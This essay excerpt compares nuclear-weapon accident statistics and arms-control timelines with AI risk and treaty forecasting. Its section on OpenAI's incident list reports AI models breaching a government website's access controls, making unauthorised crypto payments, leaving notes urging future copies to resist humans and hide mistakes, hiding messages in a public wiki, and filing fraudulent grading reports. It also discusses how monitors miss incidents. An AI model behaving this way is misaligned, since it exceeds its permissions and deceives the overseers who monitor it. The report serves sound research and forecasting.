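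The Nuclear Information Project's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* lists Damascus as the most recent known American accident, but a later incident may count, depending on the definition. In 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew did not know about, and NTI reports that nobody in the Air Force noticed they were missing for a day and a half. Nothing burned, broke or leaked, but the official definition of an accident includes the "loss" of a weapon, which could arguably cover this incident.

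### What no explosion in 32 accidents can show

The zero-event formula used earlier for years of non-use also works for accidents. With no nuclear explosion in 32 accidents, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an accident causes one is 8.9%. The rule of succession gives a best estimate of 2.9%.

Half of the 32 accidents do not belong in that calculation because they could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Crews usually kept an early bomb's core, a capsule of fissile material, apart from the rest of the weapon until they needed it. Thirteen of the accidents involved bombs with no core installed, one involved two cores and no bomb, and two involved only parts of weapons. Excluding these leaves at most 16 accidents, which raises the upper bound to 17%.

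An accident can sound much worse than it was if an account ignores the absence of a nuclear core. In July 1956 a B-47 crashed into a store of nuclear bombs at an overseas base, which the Center for Defense Information identifies as Lakenheath in eastern England. The Department of Defense reports that there were no cores in the bombs or anywhere in the building, so the worst possible outcome was a large conventional explosion. By contrast, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suggests that an explosion there could have started a third world war.

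American safety standards set a far lower limit on risk than this record could confirm. Since 1968 they have required that a weapon in an accident have no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence from accidents alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Even if each of the 1,200 weapons in the longer lists is counted as a separate trial, the upper bound on the chance of an explosion is 1 in 400. Nearly all the listed accidents also happened before designers could have built weapons to the 1968 standard.

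Confidence in the standard has to come from engineering. The first requirement is one-point safety. A modern bomb works by implosion, which requires its conventional explosive to go off at several points at almost the same time. In a crash or fire, the explosive is likely to go off at one point first, and the bomb must blow itself apart without a significant nuclear reaction. American scientists tested this from the 1950s by setting off weapons at a single point. Some early tests produced a small nuclear yield, so designers changed the weapons.

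The accident list adds little to those tests. It describes conventional explosions in ten complete bombs, but seven had no core. Of the other three, one exploded in Texas in 1958 and two at Palomares. Three explosions without a nuclear yield would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 63% on the probability that such an explosion produces one.

A second group of safeguards keeps electricity from reaching the detonators. Later weapons have switches that close only on a coded signal, which an accident is very unlikely to produce. They also have essential parts that fail early in a fire, before the heat can make the switches fail. Engineers test the switches and parts separately and multiply their failure rates. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand accidents, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million. At Goldsboro, the failures were not independent, because the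 breakup of one aircraft disabled two or three of a bomb's safety mechanisms together. Designers have since tried to make each barrier depend on different physics, which makes independence more plausible but cannot prove it.

The government's own reviewers had doubts about older weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a review in the mid-1970s found four weapon systems that needed urgent attention because of the danger of a nuclear detonation. A Sandia study in 1986 concluded that the United States could not claim to be taking every possible action to keep its assembled weapons safe. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore best read as a design requirement. Tests and physics make it believable for the newest weapons. Applying it to the Goldsboro bomb would be a mistake, since even a 1 in 100 chance of the last switch failing would have made the risk 10,000 times higher than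 the requirement allows.

An earlier standard was much looser. A 1955 Army study suggested that the acceptable chance of an accidental explosion in the United States was 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb, according to Schlosser, quoted by Hellman. A steady risk of 1 in 125 a year would still have given a 78% chance of no such explosion between 1950 and 1980, so we can't tell from the clean record whether the military met even this standard.

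### Normal accidents or reliable organisations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test two theories about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for anyone to step in. He called these normal accidents. Perrow thought extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated and people more willing to take risks.

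Researchers at Berkeley were more optimistic. They had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with very good safety records, which they credited to backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. On this high-reliability view, the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is what a well-run organisation should achieve.

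Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. His most striking example is Thule, where the B-52 was watching a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles. If the station stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. The flight was meant to prevent a false alarm, but the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs and could have caused one itself. If it had crashed at the station and a bomb had exploded, American commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, and would have had good reason to think that a war had begun.

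Baum and colleagues describe Sagan's position as a reply to Waltz's confidence in deterrence. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents like the one at Goldsboro.

The accident rates give the optimists an argument, because a system that could not learn would not have reduced its accidents per weapon by a factor of more than 100. After a B-47's wheel casting failed in January 1958 and the plane burned with a bomb aboard, the Air Force temporarily suspended its exercise alerts and checked the wheels of other B-47s. Engineers also studied the dangers of new weapons. In the early 1960s, bombs with permanently installed cores were coming into service, often on high alert, which removed the protection that had made half of the listed accidents harmless. In an October 1961 report on the safety of these weapons, later published by the National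 Security Archive, Sandia warned against assuming that equipment malfunctions were negligible.

But the learning was slow. Airborne alert continued for seven years after Goldsboro and ended only after the two accidents that spread nuclear material widely, at Palomares and Thule. The Department of Defense says it ended the alerts because of those accidents, the rising cost of the alerts, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack, which made the bombers less necessary. Jones wrote his memo on the Goldsboro bomb in 1969, after the airborne alerts he thought too dangerous for it had stopped.

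The record supports Sagan on airborne alert, because the military removed the danger mainly by ending the flights, and did so when it needed them less. The optimists have the better case on weapon design, where engineers found specific faults and fixed many of them. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't settle the dispute, because Sagan's theory allows for decades to pass before the worst accident, and high-reliability theory does not rule one out.

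### OpenAI's list of incidents

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI models by 16 October 2026. The company lists them on a page it set up after the Hugging Face break-in. The earliest case dates from January and the latest from 6 October, and most happened in May or June. OpenAI marked two of the four newest cases as critical. In one of these, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In a less serious case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to use it.

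OpenAI published nineteen cases in about nine months, or about 25 a year, but this is only the rate at which it chose to publish them. One case covers 27 occasions on which a model left notes telling its future self not to be subservient to humans (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Another covers "many" occasions on which models wrote notes about hiding mistakes. Counting occasions instead of cases would at least double the total.

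OpenAI decides what goes on the list. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour, but the framework is voluntary. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, which they used as a message board. The company decided not to announce this because it resembled incidents it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and the public learned of it from outside researchers and journalists. The Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents would have been much shorter if it had left out every crash that resembled an earlier one. Leaving out repeats may be reasonable for a list meant to describe new kinds of behaviour, but it makes the list useless for estimating a rate.

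The law requires little more. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. A European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. But the reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the wiki incident fits none of the categories neatly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the main choices in any reporting system include who must report, who receives the reports, whether near misses count and whether reporting is compulsory. Each choice would change the number of reported incidents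 even if the models behaved the same.

Comparing companies is just as difficult. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more cases because it had described more incidents in enough detail, not because its models misbehave seven times as often.

AI incidents are also much easier to miss than a fire on a bomber. OpenAI learned of three of its four newest cases, all three from June, only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and its evaluations, but monitors can fail too. In the case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found.

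Turning the cases into a rate requires a measure of exposure. The number of agent runs, or attempts at a task, would be a better measure than calendar time because the use of agents is growing so fast. AI News reports that an OpenAI monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of internal runs by coding agents, and that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each appeared in less than 1% of the traffic. One percent of ten million runs is 100,000, so dividing the 19 published cases by the number of runs could give a rate thousands of times too low for misbehaviour in general.

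A usable rate needs incidents and runs from the same period, a fixed severity threshold, and an estimate of how many incidents go undetected. Suppose a company uses a monitor to review ten million AI runs and finds 50 serious incidents. It then plants examples of serious misbehaviour in other logs, and the monitor catches half of them. The true number of incidents is probably near 100, or one in 100,000 runs. If runs vary from a minute to several days, hours of operation would be a fairer denominator.

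For attacks on outside systems, the relevant exposure is even narrower, since it includes only runs in which an agent can reach those systems. OpenAI has now blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Like the end of airborne alert, this should sharply reduce the number of incidents without making the models themselves any safer. To tell whether the models had changed, forecasters would need the rate of incidents per run with internet access.

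## How long arms control agreements took

OpenAI reports its incidents voluntarily, but binding rules for both American and Chinese developers would take an agreement between their governments. The history of nuclear treaties supports two very different estimates of how long that might take. The first major treaty came 18 years after the first bomb, but once formal talks had opened, most treaties took less than seven years, and one took only 11 months.

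| Agreement | Signed | Years after the first bomb | Formal talks opened | Years of talks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty: no tests except underground | August 1963 | 18 | October 1958 | 4.8 | since 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 | August 1965 | 2.9 | since 1970 |
| SALT I: caps on missile launchers and on missile defences | May 1972 | 27 | November 1969 | 2.5 | launchers 1972–77, defences 1972–2002 |
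| SALT II: caps on missile launchers and bombers | June 1979 | 34 | November 1972 | 6.6 | never |
| INF Treaty: no ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | December 1987 | 42 | November 1981 | 6.0 | 1988–2019 |
| START I: deep cuts in long-range weapons | July 1991 | 46 | June 1982 | 9.1 | 1994–2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | 51 | January 1994 | 2.7 | never |
| New START: lower caps on long-range weapons | April 2010 | 65 | May 2009 | 0.9 | 2011–2026 |

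These eight sets of talks lasted 4.4 years on average, with a median of 3.8.

The time from the first bomb in 1945 to the first arms control agreement depends on which event is counted. A forecaster who wants to know how soon governments might create an international body for AI could count the 12 years until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 could count as the first agreement, at 14 years, because it banned nuclear explosions, though on a continent where no state had any weapons.

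How long the Partial Test Ban took to reach depends on the starting point. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, more than nine years before the treaty. The three nuclear powers opened formal talks in 1958. The final round, in Moscow in July 1963, took less than two weeks.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments started discussing how to control nuclear weapons less than a year after Hiroshima. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented an American plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and would license and inspect less dangerous work. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of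 the Security Council could veto the punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb, destroy all existing weapons within three months, and then work out the controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after disarming. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way to check whether the Soviets were making any.

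In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent because it involved controlling Soviet factories. The commission suspended its work in 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists started up their first reactor five days before the vote. Probably no version of the plan would have worked, because a government that expected to have the bomb within a few years had little reason to accept a permanent American head start.

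### What had changed by 1963 and 1968

By 1963 the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, so a test ban would no longer stop it from getting the bomb. Fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the Cuban missile crisis had alarmed Kennedy and Khrushchev.

The test-ban talks were nevertheless stuck on inspection. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered no more than three. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. Governments could detect the other kinds of test from outside a country's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. They did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, 38 years after they began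 talks on one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible when the superpowers found a shared interest in stopping everyone else. China's test in 1964 made the danger of further spread more vivid. The United States also gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would put West German fingers on the trigger. The treaty placed most of its burden on states without the bomb, and the IAEA already existed to inspect them. (How far it slowed the spread is a separate question.)

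Both treaties required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan had. Neither made them give up any weapons or open a weapons plant to foreigners. American and Soviet inspectors first visited each other's missile bases under the INF Treaty of 1987. Many proposals for AI agreements resemble the Baruch Plan more than the test ban. If an AI agreement needs inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres, the 42 years from the first atomic bomb to the INF Treaty are a closer match than the 18 years to the test ban.

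Counting from October 1958 is also flawed because it starts with the talks that happened to succeed. Governments discussed nuclear disarmament at the United Nations and elsewhere for much of the period between 1946 and 1963. The wait for a major treaty was 17 years when counted from the first formal talks on nuclear weapons.

### Guest's forecast for AI

In a 2023 forecast, Oliver Guest estimated how long the United States and China would take to reach an agreement regulating the training of AI models. The purpose of the agreement would be to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI whose goals differ from those of its developers. For his estimate, he averaged the negotiating times of five reference classes.

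| Reference class | Guest's weight | Mean negotiating time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

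The weighted mean is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

Guest's exact weights make little difference, since equal weights give a mean of 4.6 years. The mean depends much more on the safeguards agreements, which let the IAEA inspect members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They supply 41% of the total, and without them the mean is 3.3 years.

Guest timed the safeguards agreements differently from the other classes. He counted from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its agreement came into force. For the two classes of nuclear agreements, he counted from the start of formal negotiations to signature, and for the two multilateral classes, from the first written proposal to signature. The treaty gives members at most about two years to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the countries he counted took 9.4 years on average.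 This is useful evidence that governments miss deadlines they have already accepted, but a poor guide to how long two rivals need to reach an agreement.

The classes also overlap, because the last is a subset of the one above it and a single treaty can appear in several. Guest acknowledged that this overlap makes his data look less variable than they are.

Guest derived his forecast of four years (two to eight) from this average, mainly by assuming that frightened leaders would hurry. The nuclear record offers some support for this assumption. The superpowers agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the partial test ban two months after that, though both measures were modest. Guest also noted that frightened leaders might instead delay, to learn which precautions work before committing to any.

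The four years in Guest's forecast run from what he calls a risk awareness moment, when concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme measures possible. He assumed that the public and policymakers in both the United States and China had reached this moment, and that people worried about AI were pushing hard for an agreement. Even then, he gave only a 40% chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. He got this by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

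If half of the successful agreements come within his best guess of four years, the chance of a signed agreement within four years of a risk awareness moment is only about 20%, and it never rises above about 40%.

### Talks that produced nothing

Even the 20% may be too high. Guest describes the 40% in one place as the chance that serious negotiations begin, and in another as the chance that negotiators would eventually succeed given enough time. Using the same number for both assumes that serious negotiations never fail if they have enough time. His table is no test of this assumption because it contains only signed agreements. He looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that succeed and found none.

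This censoring problem also affects the average length of bomb projects, and the same correction gives a rough idea of its size. The eight treaties took a total of 35 years of talks. The UN nuclear talks of 1946–49 and the 1977–80 talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on a comprehensive test ban each lasted about three years and failed. Adding those years to the total without adding any treaties raises the average wait from 4.4 years to 5.2.

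Some efforts never clearly end. In March 1995, states agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Almost 32 years later, they have no treaty and have barely negotiated one. Including that effort raises the average wait to 9.2 years.

| What counts as exposure | Years of talks per treaty | Chance of a treaty within four years of opening talks |
|---|---|---|
| The eight successful negotiations, plus two failures | 5.2 | 54% |
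| The same, plus the ban on fissile material | 9.2 | 35% |

The last column assumes that talks have the same chance of success each year. The list of failures is short and could be longer. For example, NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in central Europe for more than 15 years without an agreement, though those talks were mainly about conventional forces. The table also omits proposals that never led to formal talks.

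Events that have little to do with the subject also affect how long talks take. President Johnson had arranged to open what became the SALT talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them by more than a year. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in 1985, the week Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. New START took 11 months partly because its negotiators could adapt START I's system of inspections. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have no earlier treaty to adapt, so START I, which took nine years, may be the fairer comparison.

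### After signature

Guest thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signature, his AI agreement would be in force or both sides would mostly be following it informally. The eight nuclear treaties give this estimate mixed support. Three of them, the Partial Test Ban, SALT I and the INF Treaty, came into force within six months. New START took ten months, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20, and START I took more than three years because the Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime.

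The remaining two never came into force. President Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Comprehensive Test Ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. But both superpowers largely kept to SALT II's limits for several years, and the major nuclear powers stopped open testing around the time they signed the test ban. If we count those two as informally followed, the total is five out of eight, or 63%, close to Guest's 70%. The restraint on testing may not last. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing.

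Of the eight treaties, only the Partial Test Ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are still in force. The most recent to end was New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It allowed only one extension, of five years, and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for longer, but the two governments made no formal arrangement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments discussed a replacement.

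The six months passed without negotiations. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" and warned that they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

President Trump wants a new treaty to include China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The Soviet Union had a similar objection in 1946. SALT I came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. By this reasoning, an AI agreement should be easier to reach while American and Chinese developers are a few months apart than after one side has pulled far ahead.

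American nuclear talks with Russia and China have been fragile. The United States broke off its dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability after the invasion of Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association, China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

### What governments have written down about AI

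At Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Neither that summit nor the later ones in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced binding commitments, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. The Council of Europe produced a binding treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024 after a little over two years of talks. The treaty does not cover national defence, and China has not signed it.

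American and Chinese officials held their first meeting about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi signed nothing.

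The new talks have at least two possible starting dates. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first dialogue had already taken place, as part of a round of trade consultations. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the two countries had launched a dialogue.

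Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, both governments published nearly identical sentences about AI, saying they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

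Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

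The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump says nothing about AI. The three-way declaration with Russia that day covered nuclear war, the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. The summary of it in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not mention AI.

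| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | A declaration that both governments signed, November 2023 |
| Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House's account of the Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 |
| A dialogue on AI, and a channel for incidents | Matching statements by both governments, September 2026 |
| AI should always remain under human control | China's account of what Xi said, November 2026 |
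| Guardrails for AI are good | Trump's remarks, November 2026 |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview, November 2026 |

None of these limits what either country may build, sets a date for negotiating such limits, or provides for checking compliance.

Measured from the arrival of the technology, AI diplomacy is well ahead of nuclear diplomacy. Advanced AI does not exist yet, so strictly the count has not started. Even counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, governments have agreed on an incident channel within four years, while the nuclear hotline came 18 years after the first bomb. Four years after that bomb, the UN talks had just collapsed and the Soviet Union was about to test its own. But declarations and hotlines are easier to agree on than weapons and inspections, and bargaining over those caused the long nuclear delays.

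The September 2026 dialogue to exchange views probably does not count as the start of formal talks on limits. The closest nuclear parallel may be June 1967, when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey and argued for limits on missile defences. Kosygin rejected the idea. Formal talks opened 29 months later, and SALT I followed in May 1972, almost five years after the meeting. The same interval from September 2026 would end in August 2031. If the September dialogue does count as the start of formal talks, Guest's average of 4.5 years gives March 2031. Both dates assume that the talks succeed.

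Forecasters can start counting the time spent on negotiations when the two governments publish a mandate to negotiate limits, or exchange draft treaties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1965. An agreement may no longer fit the technology by the time it is ready. SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. During the two and a half years of talks, the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and the number of these warheads kept rising for years after the agreement. A limit based on the largest AI training runs of 2026 could similarly be badly out of date by 2031.

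## Which of these figures carry over to AI

An AI treaty would be a bargain between rival governments, as nuclear treaties were, so nuclear negotiating times are a reasonable first guess for AI. The link between a bomb falling from an aircraft and a misbehaving AI model is much weaker. Transfer of any figure from the nuclear record to AI needs four premises:

- Nuclear weapons and AI share some feature.
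- That feature produced the nuclear figure.
- The feature works with similar force in AI.
- One historical case is informative enough to use.

### Testing the premises

The general similarities between AI and nuclear weapons are not enough to show that AI will spread to as few countries. Hatz reports that authors usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could transform the world. Electricity also fits that description, and it spread to nearly every country.

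It is harder to show that a shared feature produced the nuclear figure. By 2003, dozens of states had enough fissile material for a bomb and had not built one, so scarce material may not be why so few states have the bomb. If politics kept the number low, a shortage of chips would not make AI spread as slowly as the bomb did. There is better evidence that the need for inspection slowed treaties, because the superpowers agreed on a test ban that needed no inspectors 24 years before they let inspectors into each other's missile bases.

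A feature can also be present in both cases but have a larger effect in one than in the other. Fear of a rival greatly sped up the bomb project, but it can't speed up AI nearly as much because AI companies already spend so heavily.

The last premise concerns generalizing from a single technology. Ord calls the wartime bomb projects "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers tried to build a bomb and historians can compare what stopped each of them. That comparison shows how much bomb projects varied under the same physics and in the same war, but forecasters need to know how much technologies differ from one another, which more nuclear data would not show.

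### Who can build it

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda explains why fissile material is easier to control than computing power. Physics lets the International Atomic Energy Agency define a "significant quantity" of enriched uranium or plutonium, and its inspectors can then check that a country has not diverted any. Nobody can set a similar threshold for computing power, because a model's data, training methods and design also affect how dangerous it is.

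Chips are still the nearest equivalent to uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz describes, argue that governments can control advanced chips because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They also see limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that one independent index ranked third in the world (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

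Uranium also shows how control of an input can weaken. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for such control to last. Controls on chips could fail similarly if more countries learn to make them. The bomb's rate of spread, one new state every 6.8 years until 2006, is therefore too low an estimate of how fast capable models will spread, and probably of how fast the ability to train them will.

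Only states have ever controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private companies make AI chips, train the models and sell access to them. Commercial competition shortens the time developers take to catch up with each other. Private ownership probably delays a treaty, because each government would have to make its own companies comply before it could promise a rival anything.

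### How people use it

A government that gives up warheads loses some security but very little income. Limits on AI would cost it far more income, because the technology has uses across the economy. They would also be harder to define. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, draws the lesson from the INF Treaty that inspectors need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. That treaty banned whole types of missile, but the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. The lost income and the difficulty of defining limits both lengthen the likely wait for a treaty.

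AI's general use may also make its effects more gradual. Iskander Rehman's 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute, *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, contrasts the immediate shock of Hiroshima with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread through economies. AI's abilities could still jump as sharply as explosive power did in 1945, but the consequences will probably arrive more slowly than they did then.

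Using nuclear weapons in war is a rare decision that no leader has made since August 1945. Companies run AI models constantly, so the 81 years of non-use have no counterpart in AI. Constant use also makes tiny risks add up. If one agent run in a billion caused a catastrophe, ten million runs a year would carry a 1% annual risk. But constant use also makes minor failures show up early and often, so forecasters can estimate their rate from AI's own record and do not need the Pentagon's list of accidents.

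A bomb also cannot look for a way around its own safety switches. Rehman notes that even the doomsday machine people feared in the Cold War was "a rudimentary object", whereas AI developers may have to control a system that can outwit them. Suppose there are 100 ways past a barrier, each with an independent 1% chance of working. An accident that tests one of them gets through 1% of the time, while a system that tries them all gets through 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). The 32 American accidents without a nuclear explosion are therefore very weak evidence about an AI that searches for a way out.

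Freitas-Groff argues that killing every person by accident is difficult, and that extinction becomes more likely if something is pursuing it. The ability to act could also make AI safer than a bomb, since a well-trained model can refuse a harmful order. The net effect on the danger depends on how reliably developers can shape what their models try to do.

### How fast it changes

AI models already do a growing share of AI research, whereas nuclear weapons played no part in designing their successors. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index of AI abilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace rose by 90%. The change roughly coincides with new training methods, so it does not show that AI sped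 up its own development.

Faster progress can shorten or lengthen a lag. A rival that is 8 points behind needs about seven months to reach the leader's current score at 14 points a year, and 16 months at 6 points a year. But if the leader's models are good enough to speed up research and the rival's are not, the rival falls further behind every month. The effect of self-acceleration on the time from a breakthrough to a finished technology is clearer, because it should shorten that time. Self-acceleration also makes any annual hazard estimate go out of date quickly, whereas nuclear forecasters can average over decades because the weapons and the people who control them change slowly.

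### What governments can see

Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb does to a city, whereas experts still disagree about the danger of AI. Several of the works that Hatz reviews draw this contrast. The disagreement should make restraint weaker and treaties slower for AI. The adjustment to the nuclear figures should be small, though, because a demonstration of harm seems neither enough to produce agreement quickly nor necessary for it. The first major nuclear treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima, and governments signed the Bletchley declaration before any AI catastrophe.

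Verification is a more serious obstacle. In 1949 paper filters on American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test. Analysts still disagreed about what the samples meant, and Panda writes that President Truman seems to have doubted well after 1949 that the Soviets had a bomb. Rehman expects no comparable means of detection for AI. A company could train a far more capable model without any visible sign outside its data centre, and people might take a long time to agree on what it had built.

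Checking that a rival obeys an AI treaty would be harder still, because a developer can copy or alter software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, which Hatz cites as a counterpoint to the sceptics. Baker argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Counting the chips in a known data centre sounds feasible, but finding a hidden data centre, or establishing what the chips have computed, would take methods that no treaty has yet tested. Until one does, forecasters should expect an AI treaty with inspections to take longer than the nuclear average.

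| Nuclear weapons | AI | Nuclear figure affected | Direction for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce fissile material | Chips, and weights that anyone can copy | Pace of spread | Faster |
| State monopoly | Private companies | Pace of spread; time to a treaty | Faster spread; probably a slower treaty |
| One destructive use | Many uses | Size of the jump; time to a treaty | More gradual effects; slower treaty |
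| Use is a rare decision | Constant use | Years without use; incidents per year | No counterpart; many more incidents |
| Inert device | System that acts | Chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe | Higher, unless models reliably refuse to do harm |
| Mature weapon | May speed its own development | Time from discovery to weapon; first follower's lag; annual hazard | Shorter; either way; less stable |
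| Harm shown in 1945 | Disputed harm | Years without use; time to a treaty | Weaker restraint; slightly slower treaty |
| Tests that others can detect | Training that others may not notice | Time to a treaty | Slower |

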